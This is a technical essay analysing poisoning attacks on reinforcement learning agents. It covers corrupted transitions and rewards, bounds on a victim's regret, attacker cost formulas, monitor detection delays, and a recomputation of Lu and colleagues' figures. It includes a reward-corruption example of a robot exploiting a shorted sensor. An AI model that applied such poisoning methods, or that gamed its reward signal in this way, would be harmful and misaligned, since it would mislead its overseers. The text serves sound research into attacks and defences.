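A learner that does not trust its probabilities at all can treat the problem as a robust MDP and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over a set of possible kernels. From state 0, each of the four deterministic policies guarantees only 0.6. Tossing a fair coin in each state guarantees 3.39 from state 0 and 3.91 from state 1, the most that any policy depending only on the current state can guarantee. The coin-tossing policy's average value from state 0 is also 3.39, well below the 4.65 a learner can get by using the prior.

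Robust planning becomes manageable under an assumption called rectangularity. In its strictest form, the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. Denton (2023) notes that the problem is NP-hard once this assumption is relaxed. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that even finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof uses a network of places where the agent earns reward only at its starting point. An adversary can keep the agent away for the maximum possible time only if the network has a round trip that visits every place once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is a well-known hard problem.

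The assumption can make the planner far too pessimistic. In the two-state environment, a rectangular set would include a kernel under which both actions keep the agent in state 0 and move it out of state 1. No policy can then guarantee more than 0.6 from state 0 or 0.84 from state 1. But that kernel has prior probability zero, because in both X₁ and X₂ one of the two actions always moves the agent.

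### One step under the true kernel

None of these policies lets the agent learn from what happens after deployment. Grand-Clément gives an example of how much this can matter. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which leads to a good state and which to a bad one, and returns to the start after each choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy that ignores the past guarantees an expected return of 2.37. An agent that picks at random once, sees the result and then always chooses the right action guarantees 4.29, out of a possible 4.74.

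The two-state environment works the same way, since the first move under the true kernel shows which kernel it is. Lu and colleagues don't consider an agent that uses this information, so the calculation below is not theirs.

From state 0, the agent tries either action. Half the time it moves to state 1 and gets the full 8.7. The other half it stays where it is, earns 0.06, and follows the best policy from then on. Its expected value is

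$$\tfrac12\times 8.7+\tfrac12\,(0.06+0.9\times 8.7)=\tfrac12\,(8.7+7.89)=8.295 .$$

From state 1, half the time it stays, as it wanted to, and gets the full 9.5. The other half it moves to state 0, earns 0.3, and then acts optimally:

$$\tfrac12\times 9.5+\tfrac12\,(0.3+0.9\times 8.7)=\tfrac12\,(9.5+8.13)=8.815 .$$

The average loss is 8.7 − 8.295 = 0.405 from state 0 and 9.5 − 8.815 = 0.685 from state 1. The best fixed deterministic policy for each state loses 8.7 − 4.65 = 4.05 from state 0 and 9.5 − 5.89 = 3.61 from state 1.

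| Policy | Average from state 0 | Average from state 1 | Worst kernel, from state 0 | Worst kernel, from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 4.65 | 5.17 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Same action | 1.41 | 5.89 | 0.60 | 2.29 |
| Fair coin in each state | 3.39 | 3.91 | 3.39 | 3.91 |
| Clock: a first in state 0, otherwise b | 5.37 | 5.89 | 2.05 | 2.29 |
| Adapts after one step | 8.295 | 8.815 | 7.89 | 8.13 |
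| Knows the kernel | 8.70 | 9.50 | 8.70 | 9.50 |

The adapting agent's loss from state 0 is exactly a tenth of the loss under a fixed policy. Staying in state 0 by mistake adds a loss of 0.81 each time. A fixed policy repeats the mistake forever, for a total loss of 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1, while the adapting agent makes it once. Agents that look further ahead gain more from correcting themselves.

The general model of such an agent is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the agent updates its belief about the kernel by Bayes' rule after every move and chooses actions based on both its state and its belief. We can treat each combination of state and belief as a state in a larger MDP with a single known kernel, so there is again a policy that is best from every starting point. The larger MDP has only six states in the example, because the belief in X₁ can only be 0, one half or 1, but in realistic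 problems the number of possible beliefs can be enormous. In principle, the best history-dependent policy can't be worse than a policy that uses only the state and the time. However, Su and Petrik report that the history-dependent policies computed by existing algorithms did worse in their tests than their own policies, which use only the state and the time.

### How invincible is the attack?

The adapting agent is a counterexample to Lu and colleagues' claim that their attack is effective whatever defence the victim uses. It learns nothing from training, yet its regret is only 0.685, even measured from the starting state where it loses most. Theorem 3.1 guarantees a regret of about 3.61 in this environment, but only for policies that choose an action from the current state alone. An agent that starts with the right actions for X₁ and adapts if they fail loses nothing when X₁ is true, although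 its policy isn't π*(X₁). So no positive gap ε separates the best policy from all the others, and the theorem's second assumption fails.

Lu and colleagues assume that the agent's belief stays ambiguous. This holds during training but not after deployment, when the agent sees the true kernel. The attack is therefore unbeatable only if the victim fixes its whole policy before it first acts in the real environment.

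Many victims use policies without a memory, often for good reasons. Grand-Clément notes that policies that depend on the whole history are hard to store and deploy, and Su and Petrik prefer memoryless policies partly because people can understand and analyse them more easily. A hospital that issues a treatment guideline, for example, needs a rule it can write down and check in advance. Steimle's thesis treats the adaptive and non-adaptive problems separately.

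An agent that is free to adapt may also have no chance to recover. For example, an agent might be locked in state 0 for good if it fails to leave on its first move. It would learn which kernel is true just as quickly as before, but the knowledge would be useless. It would earn 8.7 half the time and 0.6 the other half, so its average loss would be 4.05, the same as for the best fixed deterministic policy. The air-defence story has this form. After its probes, the observer launches one large attack, and by the time the attack reveals whether the defences are real, the drones are gone. If the observer could attack in small waves, the first wave would reveal most of what the deception had hidden.

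Adapting also takes longer when the kernels are similar. Suppose the action meant to move the agent does so only 60% of the time, and the other action moves it 40% of the time. Each step then provides only 0.117 bits of evidence on average about which kernel is true. Starting from even odds, the agent needs about 57 steps to reach odds of 100 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 57 steps away is worth about 0.25% of an immediate one. The agent can act on weaker evidence sooner, but it can no longer avoid most of the loss with a single experiment. In the extreme case, two environments behave identically until the one decision that matters.

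### Corruption that continues in use

The adapting agent also relies on seeing the real environment accurately once it is deployed, though continued corruption doesn't always hurt it. If an attacker relabels the states during training and keeps the same relabelling afterwards, an agent that learned from its actual rewards will still act well, because its policy fits the labels it sees. The harm in the state-relabelling attack comes from the labels changing back at deployment. Lasting corruption does more damage when it affects the rewards, because the agent may then never find out how well it is doing.

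*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent whose observed reward can differ from the true reward. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. In the model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns that into the reward the agent observes. The agent always knows which state it is in and can keep learning forever, but only from observed rewards. No attacker is necessary, since a faulty sensor or a badly written reward program has the same effect.

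A no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true reward function may be combined with any corruption function, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function is changed so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. Let M be the most true reward that any agent could collect over t steps in the original environment, m the least, and G the amount that this agent collects. Its regret in the original is M − G. In the mirror image it collects t − G and could have collected at most t − m, so its regret there is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2.

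The observations leak no information about which of two equally likely environments is real, no matter how many the agent collects. Everitt and colleagues conclude that no agent can outperform a random one, but their theorem doesn't prove this. For example, if one action leads to the first of two states and nine actions lead to the second, an agent that picks actions at random spends nine tenths of its time in the second state and can lose 0.9 per step. An agent that visits the two states equally often never loses more than 0.5 per step.

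Allowing any corruption is an extreme assumption, so Everitt and colleagues also study a case where certain states are known to be safe and at most q of the others are corrupt. An agent can still do very badly if q is at least two. The paper considers an agent that knows rewards may be false and maximises its expected true reward under its own beliefs. After exploring, it settles on a favourite state, but the same observations fit an environment in which that state is the worst and the one that looks worst is the best. With ten risky states, the agent can lose 0.9 per step forever. This is a worst-case result, with the environment chosen to defeat the agent's beliefs, whereas Lu and colleagues average regret over a prior that the learner knows to be correct.

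In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cannot check one state's reward from another state. It learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where the sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" when the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

Suppose there are two states with possible rewards 0 and 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. The agent receives the same report from both states: the first has reward 0 and the second has reward 1. The report must be true, because a false one would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent that sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second can rule out only one of the four possible pairs of true rewards, 1 in the first state and 0 in the second.

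For the general case, Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if each state's reward is observable either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q sources, most of them always report the true reward. For an agent that maximises expected true reward, average regret per step then shrinks to zero. The proof requires the agent to be able to get from any state to any other at all times, which rules out traps like the locked version of state 0.

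Some kinds of feedback meet the condition more easily than others. A supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is in a safe laboratory, and stories can describe almost any state from almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable, because it mainly informs the agent about nearby states. In one example, the agent always sees a person choose the action that favours the second of two states. Either the person prefers that state, or the agent misperceives actions there and the person prefers the other one. Both explanations predict the same observations, so the agent can't tell them apart however long it watches.

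If no other source is available, Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent avoid relying on a single state by picking at random among all the states with a high observed reward, a method called quantilisation. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average loss is at most about 0.06 per step. They tested this in a small grid with one corrupt tile that appeared to have the highest reward. With four good tiles, a standard learning algorithm earned an average true reward of 0.009 and the randomising agent earned 0.765. With only one good tile, the randomising agent earned 0.049 at the same setting because it had hardly any good states to choose from.

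All of these results depend on the agent knowing which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the state signal is also corrupt, as it would be if an attacker kept changing the state labels during use.

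## Regret when the agent believes the corrupted model

A trusting learner, unlike informed learners, robust planners and agents that randomise among good states, ignores the possibility that training misled it. It works out the best policy for the shown kernel Y and uses that policy under the true kernel X. The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds the resulting loss in terms of the distance between Y and X.

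### The simulation lemma

Each row of a kernel is the distribution of next states for one state and one action. Let d be the largest total variation distance between matching rows of X and Y. For any state and action, the probability of any event at the next step then differs by at most d between the two kernels. Suppose the attacker does not change the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the current state and action. All values then lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

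Take a single policy π first and compare its values under the two kernels. The first reward is the same under both, so the difference comes from what happens next:

$$V_X^\pi(s)-V_Y^\pi(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}X(s')\big[V_X^\pi(s')-V_Y^\pi(s')\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[X(s')-Y(s')\big]V_Y^\pi(s').$$

Here X(s′) and Y(s′) are short for the entries in the row for s and π(s). Let M be the largest gap between the two values at any state. The first sum is an average of such gaps, so it is at most M. The second sum compares the same values under two distributions that differ by at most d. In the worst case, a share d of the probability moves from the least valuable state to the most valuable one, which changes the average by d/(1 − γ). So M ≤ γM + γd/(1 − γ), and therefore

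$$M\le\frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Now let π* be the best policy under X and π̂ the best under Y. Switching kernels changes the value of either policy by at most M, and under Y the policy π̂ is at least as good as π*. Hence

$$V_X^{\pi^*}\le V_Y^{\pi^*}+M\le V_Y^{\hat\pi}+M\le V_X^{\hat\pi}+2M,$$

and the trusting learner loses at most 2γd/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much value is at stake in each wrong prediction, and the other reflects how many steps the agent has in which to make errors. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.8 out of a possible 10. Above d = 0.056, the bound exceeds 10 and is useless. With γ = 0.99, the bound becomes useless at about d = 0.005. If rewards also depend on the next state, as in the two-state environment, the γ in the numerator disappears and the bound of 1.8 becomes 2.

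Is the lemma too pessimistic? Consider an agent in a good state that earns 1 per step. If it falls into a bad state, it earns nothing from then on. Under X, action a is perfectly safe and action b leads to a fall with probability 2d. Under Y, both actions lead to a fall with probability d, except for a tiny difference that makes b look better. Every row has changed by d, give or take that difference. The trusting learner picks b and loses

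$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma+2\gamma d}.$$

For small d, this is almost exactly 2γd/(1 − γ)², so the lemma is nearly tight in that range. For larger d, the bound can be sharpened because matching rows share at least 1 − d of their probability, and only the remaining d can send the agent to different states. Using this in the derivation replaces one factor of 1 − γ with 1 − γ + γd. The table compares both forms with the example for γ = 0.9.

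| Change in each row, d | Simulation lemma | Sharper form | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1.80 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| 0.05 | 9.00 | 6.21 | 4.74 |
| 0.10 | useless | 9.47 | 6.43 |

A change of one percentage point per row can thus cost about 15% of the reward.

### From KL divergence to distance

Limits on an attacker often bound the KL divergence, because it determines how fast a monitor can detect a change. Pinsker's inequality turns such a limit into one on d, since a divergence of D nats allows a total variation distance of at most √(D/2).

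The proof, for two distributions P and Q, reduces every case to a choice between two outcomes. Let A be the set of outcomes that are more probable under P than under Q, and write p and q for its probability under each. The total variation distance is p − q. Reporting only whether an outcome fell in A is a computation on the data, which cannot increase the divergence, so

$$D\ge p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

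As q decreases from p with p held fixed, the right side grows from zero at the rate (p − q)/(q(1 − q)). The quantity 2(p − q)² also grows from zero, but at the rate 4(p − q), which is never faster because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. The divergence is therefore at least 2(p − q)², which rearranges to Pinsker's inequality.

If no row of the kernel diverges by more than D nats, the trusting learner loses at most

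$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2D}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1.8 requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats per row, and above 0.0062 nats there is no guarantee. Because the guaranteed loss grows with the square root of the divergence, halving it requires cutting the permitted divergence to a quarter. A monitor then needs about four times as long to detect an attack that uses the full permitted divergence. By Russo and Proutiere's delay formula, a monitor that knows the honest kernel and accepts one false alarm per million steps needs about 69,000 steps to detect a divergence of 0.0002 nats per step.

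Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact when the altered outcomes had a probability of about one half, but loose when they were rare. In the example with the bad state, raising the chance of a fall under action a from 0 to 1% gives a divergence of 0.01 nats from X to Y. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the distance by 0.071, which is seven times the true distance and makes the resulting limit on the loss useless. A defender who knows d directly should use d instead of this bound.

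### Size and leakage

The simulation lemma depends on the size of the change and not on leakage, while the reverse is true of the informed learner's lower bounds. Suppose an attacker replaces each kernel it would have shown with another, using a one-to-one rule. An informed learner knows the rule and can undo it, so the leakage and this learner's regret stay the same. But the distance between the true and shown kernels may change completely, and with it a trusting learner's loss.

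Leakage doesn't reflect how similar the kernels are. Suppose the two versions of the two-state environment differ only slightly, so that the action more likely to move the agent does so 50.5% of the time and the other action 49.5%. The two kernels are still equally likely, so a constant decoy still hides one bit. But the informed learner now loses only 0.04 on average instead of 4.33, because mistaking one kernel for the other hardly matters.

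Low leakage implies a lower bound on the informed learner's regret. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on the trusting learner's regret, which also applies to the informed learner because it can always imitate a trusting one and so never has higher regret. If the attacker's cost function is d itself, a budget of B limits the average distance to B, and no attack within that budget can make either learner lose more than 2γB/(1 − γ)² on average, even if the attack leaks nothing.

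The floor and the ceiling can be close. In the example with the bad state, suppose the safe action is equally likely to be a or b, and the attacker always shows the kernel in which both are equally risky, so the leakage is zero. With d = 0.01, a learner that must fix its policy in advance loses 1.53 half the time, or 0.76 on average, while the ceiling is 1.8. The attacker needs only a small change because the true kernels are close together, on either side of the one it shows.

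### Choosing the policy that the victim learns

The simulation lemma also implies that an attacker must change some row by at least L(1 − γ)²/(2γ) to make the victim learn a policy that loses L. For a loss of 5 with γ = 0.9, the minimum change is 0.028. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in detail. Its attacker knows the true environment and may alter both rewards and transitions. The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes a target policy the best one in the altered environment.

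They score a policy by its average reward per step, which for γ < 1 is (1 − γ) times its discounted total. The target's score must beat that of every other deterministic policy by a margin ε. For each pair of state and action, the attacker pays

$$C_r\,\big|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)\big|+C_p\sum_{s'}\big|\hat P(s,a,s')-P(s,a,s')\big|,$$

where R and P are the true rewards and transition probabilities, the hats mark the altered ones, and C_r and C_p set the relative cost of the two kinds of change. The total cost combines these amounts in an ℓp norm, which can range from their sum to their maximum. If the attacker alters only transitions, C_p is one half and the norm is the maximum, the total cost is exactly d.

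As stated, the problem has one constraint for every rival policy, or almost 17 million in the earlier example with 12 states and 4 actions. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that checking the target policy's neighbours, which choose a different action in exactly one state, is enough. This reduces the number of constraints to 36. They also forbid the attacker from reducing any transition probability below a fraction δ of its original value, so that every state stays reachable.

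Their lower bound on the cost depends on how bad the target really is. Suppose the agent deviates from the target policy for one step and then returns to it. Let G be the most value that it can gain this way in the true environment, and let W be the difference between the highest and lowest state values under the target policy. Then

$$\text{cost}\ge\frac{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta\alpha}{2/C_r+\gamma W/C_p}\;G,$$

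where α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next-state distributions of different actions overlap. If the target is already optimal, G is zero and so is the bound. The cost rises when a deviation is tempting and falls when some states are much worse than others, because the attacker can then ruin an action by making it lead to a bad state slightly more often.

For attacks on transitions alone, this bound resembles the reversed simulation lemma. Setting C_p to one half, dropping the term with α and setting W to its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives d ≥ G(1 − γ)²/(2γ). This has the same multiplier as the lemma, but applies it to the gain from one deviation instead of the whole loss. When the states have similar values, W is smaller and the bound by Rakhsha and colleagues becomes stronger.

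The upper bound comes from an explicit attack that makes every rival action look worse. Lowering a reward by one unit costs C_r and reduces the action's value by one. Moving one unit of transition probability from a good state to the worst one costs 2C_p and reduces the action's value by γ times the difference between the two states' values. Changing transitions therefore costs less for the same reduction if γC_r times that difference exceeds 2C_p. In the simulations, C_r = 3, C_p = 1 and γ = 0.99, so this holds when the states' values differ by more than 0.67. The attack changes transitions as long as this condition holds, then lowers rewards to achieve the rest of the required reduction.

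Attacks on transitions alone don't always work. In a chain of four states, Rakhsha and colleagues found no such attack for margins above 0.75, while attacks that could change rewards always succeeded if the changes were large enough. Attacking both rewards and transitions could require much smaller changes than attacking either alone. Finding the best combination is a hard, non-convex problem, and their approximate method took 273 seconds for a chain of 100 states. If the attacker leaves the target's own actions unaltered, the problem splits into separate convex problems for each remaining pair of state and action, and the same chain takes 1.3 seconds. This restricted attack requires larger changes when the attack is one-off, but has an advantage against a victim that learns step by step.

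Such a victim follows the target policy more and more often. If the attacker alters only actions outside that policy, it incurs a cost only when the victim deviates, so the average cost per step falls towards zero. For agents that maximise average reward, the number of deviations grows no faster than the victim's regret in the altered environment divided by ε. The attack cost is therefore lower for a learner that quickly finds the best policy than for a slow one. In the simulations, the average cost kept falling for UCRL, an algorithm whose regret per step shrinks to zero. It levelled off for a version of Q-learning that never stopped exploring, because every exploratory action added to the cost.

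Rakhsha and colleagues treat an attack as stealthy if it changes the environment only slightly, but even a small change is obvious if it takes the agent to a state that should be impossible to reach. In their simulations, each action has a 10% chance of sending the agent to a random state, so no state is impossible to reach.

They don't calculate leakage, but the form of the attack shows roughly what it would be. When the attacker leaves the target's own actions alone, the victim sees the true rewards and transitions for those actions. The attack mainly hides how good the alternatives are. In the reward-only version, the attacker lowers the reward of a tempting action just enough to satisfy the margin, so two different true rewards can lead to the same shown reward. An informed learner can't tell which is correct, but it can infer that the true reward was at least as high as the shown one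 and that the action is worth reconsidering. Most of the harm therefore depends on the victim believing the corrupted model.

### When rewards have a floor

The attacker in that model can lower rewards without limit. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) study the case where altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, like genuine ones. Training consists of K episodes of H steps each. The attacker sits between the agent and the environment and can replace the agent's action, change the reward it sees, or both, but only when the agent departs from the target policy. If the attacker could also intervene when the agent follows that policy, the total manipulation could grow in proportion to K.

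They prove that neither power is always enough by itself. For example, changing rewards can fail when the agent chooses between two rooms at the first of three steps. The target policy enters a poor room, where every step earns 0.1, for a total of 0.3. Entering the rich room deviates from the target policy, so the attacker can reduce the reward for that step to zero. But the next two steps each earn 1 if the agent follows the target policy inside the rich room, and the attacker may not change those rewards. The rich room still earns the agent a total of 2, so the agent keeps choosing it.

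Replacing actions can also fail if the target action has the lowest value in some state, because the attacker then has no worse action to substitute. It can at best execute the target action whatever the agent chooses. All actions in that state then look equally good to the agent, so it has no reason to prefer the target.

An attacker who can change both actions and rewards can always succeed. Whenever the agent deviates, the attacker executes the target action instead and reports a reward of zero. The agent's choices then don't affect which states it reaches, and only the target action earns a reward. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the environment. Rangi and colleagues show that against a learner whose regret grows like √K, the total corruption needed grows at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on H and the rewards. No attack can succeed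 against every such learner with much less corruption, because at least one known algorithm still learns well if the total corruption grows more slowly than √K.

With unbounded rewards, the attacker can again succeed by changing rewards alone, also at a cost of about √K. It learns the rewards during training and subtracts a little extra to cover its uncertainty.

The combined attack hides more than the one by Rakhsha and colleagues because the agent never finds out where its other actions would have led. It still leaks the effect of the target actions, which is all an informed learner needs in some environments, such as the two-state one. Rangi and colleagues measure cost and how often the victim follows the target, not leakage, so they don't address when the remaining information would be useful.

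### Corruption of part of a training run

A learner has a better chance if some of its training is uncorrupted. Researchers studying corruption-robust learning assume that an adversary alters some episodes of a single underlying environment and that the learner doesn't know which. They measure the total alteration by a corruption level C and look for algorithms whose regret grows slowly with C. This regret is summed over all K training episodes, so dividing it by K gives the average loss per episode.

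*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) defines C as the number of corrupted episodes. The adversary may replace all the rewards and transitions in those episodes. The algorithm runs several learners in parallel, each using a different share of the data. The first uses about half of the episodes, the next a quarter, and so on. A learner that uses only a fraction 1/C of the episodes will get about one corrupted episode, which has little effect on it. It learns slowly, but it can rule out bad actions for the faster learners, which are more vulnerable to corruption. For a fixed C, the regret over K episodes grows like √K, as it does without corruption.

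They also point out that regret of order CH is unavoidable, because the adversary can put the reward on whichever action the agent is least likely to choose. (With A actions, the exact figure for this construction is (1 − 1/A)CH, since the agent still picks the rewarded action some of the time.)

Counting corrupted episodes gives a tiny alteration the same weight as a complete one. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead add up how much each episode changes. For each episode, they compare the expected value after one step in the true and altered environments, take the largest difference over all states, actions and possible future values between 0 and 1, and multiply it by H. If the adversary leaves rewards unchanged, this largest difference equals the total variation distance d from the simulation lemma, so the episode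 adds Hd to the corruption level.

Their algorithm also runs several learners, each designed for a different guess at C, and compares their results to find which guesses are too low. It achieves regret of order √K + C without knowing C in advance. The next table applies this and earlier bounds to a million episodes with C = 10,000, which could mean 1,000 episodes of ten steps with entirely false transitions. The total reward in an episode is at most 1, and the figures omit constants, logarithms and factors for the size of the environment.

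| Form of the regret bound | Average loss per episode |
|---|---|
| √K + C | 0.01 |
| √((1 + C)K) | 0.10 |
| √K + C^(1/3) K^(2/3) | 0.22 |
| (1 + C)^(1/4) K^(3/4) | 0.32 |
| √K + C² | useless |

The last form, as Wei and colleagues note, is useful only if C is below √K, or 1,000 in this case.

In environments with few states, these algorithms can estimate each transition probability by counting how often the transition occurred. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, analyse learners that know the rewards and instead choose a whole kernel from a set of candidates. In their analysis, the corruption of a transition is the largest relative change in the probability of any next state. This can be far larger than d. For example, raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as 1, although the total variation distance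 is only 0.001. The adversary cannot make an impossible transition possible or a possible one impossible, so the swap in the two-state environment falls outside their model.

The learner picks the kernel that makes the observed transitions most probable, but gives less weight to observations of states and actions it is still uncertain about. A false observation does the most damage there, because few others contradict it. The regret has one term that grows like √K and another proportional to CH and to a measure of the complexity of the set of candidate kernels.

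Ye and colleagues also prove that the second part is necessary. In a linear MDP, where k known features of the state and action determine the transition probabilities, the complexity measure is of order k. For a long enough training run, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{(H-2)(k-1)\,C}{64}$$

in some environment. This matches the CHk in the upper bound, apart from constants and logarithms. With ten steps per episode, eleven features and C = 100, it comes to 125. Since an episode earns at most 1, the adversary has destroyed the entire reward of 125 episodes.

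They also consider a learner that receives a fixed set of K recorded episodes, some of them corrupted, and must choose one policy from them. This is closer to the model of Lu and colleagues, in which all learning comes before deployment. Corruption adds a loss of order CH/(κK), where κ measures how well the records distinguish the candidate kernels, and every learner loses at least order C/(κK) in some case. More data therefore reduces the loss from corruption only if the share of corruption, C/K, falls.

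### When every episode is false

If the attacker of Lu and colleagues shows the same false kernel throughout training, then C grows with every episode.

Under Lykouris and colleagues' definition, C equals K no matter how small the change is. The unavoidable term CH then becomes KH, the entire reward the agent could collect.

Under the definition of Wei and colleagues, C is HdK, and the average loss per episode is of order

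$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K}+Hd .$$

More training shrinks the first term but not the second. With ten steps per episode and d = 0.01, the second term is a tenth of the possible reward. A trusting learner already has a similar guarantee without any special algorithm. With γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of about ten steps, the simulation lemma limits its loss to 1.8 out of 10, or 18%. The robust bound also contains a factor equal to the number of states times the number of actions, which the table above omits. With ten states and four actions, that factor is 40, which makes the bound useless. Robust algorithms help when corruption is concentrated in a small share of the episodes, because the other episodes provide evidence against the false ones. If the same false kernel generates every episode, the data contain no such evidence.

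A longer training run can even invalidate a guarantee. When the corruption level C is unknown, Ye and colleagues let the designer set a tolerance for it in advance. A tolerance of about √K, again ignoring constants, adds almost nothing to the regret. If C exceeds the tolerance, their only bound grows in proportion to K. If each episode adds 0.01 to C, then C passes √K after 10,000 episodes.

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, point out that corrupting a single state or a single time step is enough to cause this, if it happens in every episode. They propose a model for environments with a few such weak points. An adversary controls the transitions at Λ of the H steps in every episode, and the other transitions follow a fixed kernel. Their algorithm keeps separate statistics for each possible outcome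 of the adversarial steps, because what happens between those steps is still predictable once their outcomes are known. If the adversarial steps are consecutive, the regret is of order

$$H\sqrt{K(SA)^{\Lambda+1}}$$

for S states and A actions, with no term for the size of the corruption. The number of adversarial steps matters a great deal, however. With ten states and four actions, the bound is below the trivial limit of HK only after 1,600 episodes for one adversarial step, 64,000 for two and 2.56 million for three. If the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, its regret grows like K^(2/3) instead of √K.

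Corrupted losses are much easier to handle than corrupted transitions. (A loss is the reverse of a reward, so the agent tries to keep it small.) *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) studies an adversary that can change only the losses, while the kernel is unknown but fixed. The regret has the form U + √(UC), where U grows only like the square of log K. Even if the adversary alters every loss as much as possible, so that C = HK, the regret grows only like √K, up to logarithmic factors.

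Neither 2026 result protects an agent that trains in a false environment and then moves to the true one, because both papers compare the agent with the best fixed policy for the episodes that actually took place, including the adversary's changes. Wei et al. and Ye et al. instead compare the agent with the best policy for the uncorrupted environment.

| Work | What it counts as corruption | Environment in which it measures regret | If every episode is corrupted |
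|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Corrupted episodes | Altered | Regret up to the entire reward |
| Wei and colleagues | H times the largest change, summed over episodes | Uncorrupted | Average loss stops falling |
| Ye and colleagues | Largest relative change in a probability, summed over episodes | Uncorrupted | Average loss stops falling |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues | Adversarial steps per episode | Altered | Average loss still falls, but slowly |
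| Li and colleagues | Total change in losses | Altered | Average loss still falls |

(Lykouris and colleagues define regret in the altered episodes, but bound it by the regret in the uncorrupted environment plus CH.)

When the false kernel is constant, regret depends on the environment used to measure it. If an agent in the two-state environment trains under X₂ while X₁ is true, it soon learns the best policy for X₂. Its average regret approaches zero when measured under X₂, but the same policy loses up to 8.66 under X₁.

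## The bounds tested on numbers and in simulated environments

Lu and colleagues test their attack on a small planning problem and on three learning tasks in simulated environments. The planning problem can be solved exactly by hand, so it is a good check on both their numbers and their theorem.

### The three-state example

The environment has three states, 0, 1 and 2, arranged in a circle, and three actions called left, right and stay. Under X₁, the names are accurate. Left moves the agent one place back (from 0 to 2, from 1 to 0, from 2 to 1), right moves it one place forward, and stay keeps it where it is. Under X₂, left moves the agent forward, right keeps it in place and stay moves it back. The two kernels are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.9. The reward depends on where the agent was and where it ends up:

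| From | To 0 | To 1 | To 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| State 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| State 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

As in the two-state environment, the agent should go to the state with the large reward and stay there. Under X₁ this means moving left in state 0, moving right in state 1 and staying in state 2, or (left, right, stay) for short. Under X₂ it means (stay, left, right).

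The attacker shows each kernel with probability one half, regardless of which is true, so the learner gets no information about the true kernel. Lu and colleagues search all 27 policies and report that the learner's best response is (left, left, stay), a compromise between the two optimal policies. They give its regret as 3.84, or 44.3% of the value of the best policy from its best starting state.

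These figures are a little off. The exact ones below follow directly from the kernels and rewards in the preprint, though they don't come from Lu and colleagues.

Under the right policy, an agent in state 2 earns 0.95 at every step, for a total of 0.95/0.1 = 9.5. From either other state, it earns 0.15 and then moves to state 2, for a total of 0.15 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.7. The preprint has 8.658 and 7.858 instead.

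The difference comes from how Lu and colleagues compute values. Their program starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly updates each value from the others until a full sweep changes every value by less than a small threshold. If the starting guess is zero, n sweeps count only the first n rewards in state 2, which gives 9.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), or 8.658 at n = 23. The largest change is 0.104 in the 22nd sweep and 0.094 in the 23rd, so a threshold of 0.1 would have stopped the program after the 23rd sweep.

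Twenty-three sweeps also reproduce the rest of the preprint's numbers for this example:

| Quantity | Preprint | After 23 sweeps | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value from state 2 | 8.658 | 8.658 | 9.50 |
| Best value from state 0 or 1 | 7.858 | 7.858 | 8.70 |
| (left, right, stay) under X₂, from state 0 or 1 | 0.911 | 0.911 | 1.00 |
| (left, right, stay) under X₂, from state 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
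| Regret of (left, left, stay) | 3.84 | 3.84 | 4.29 |
| The same regret as a share of the best value | 44.3% | 44.3% | 45.2% |

Lu and colleagues had a way to avoid this error. For their two-state environment, they found the values by solving the linear equations directly.

### The best policy without information

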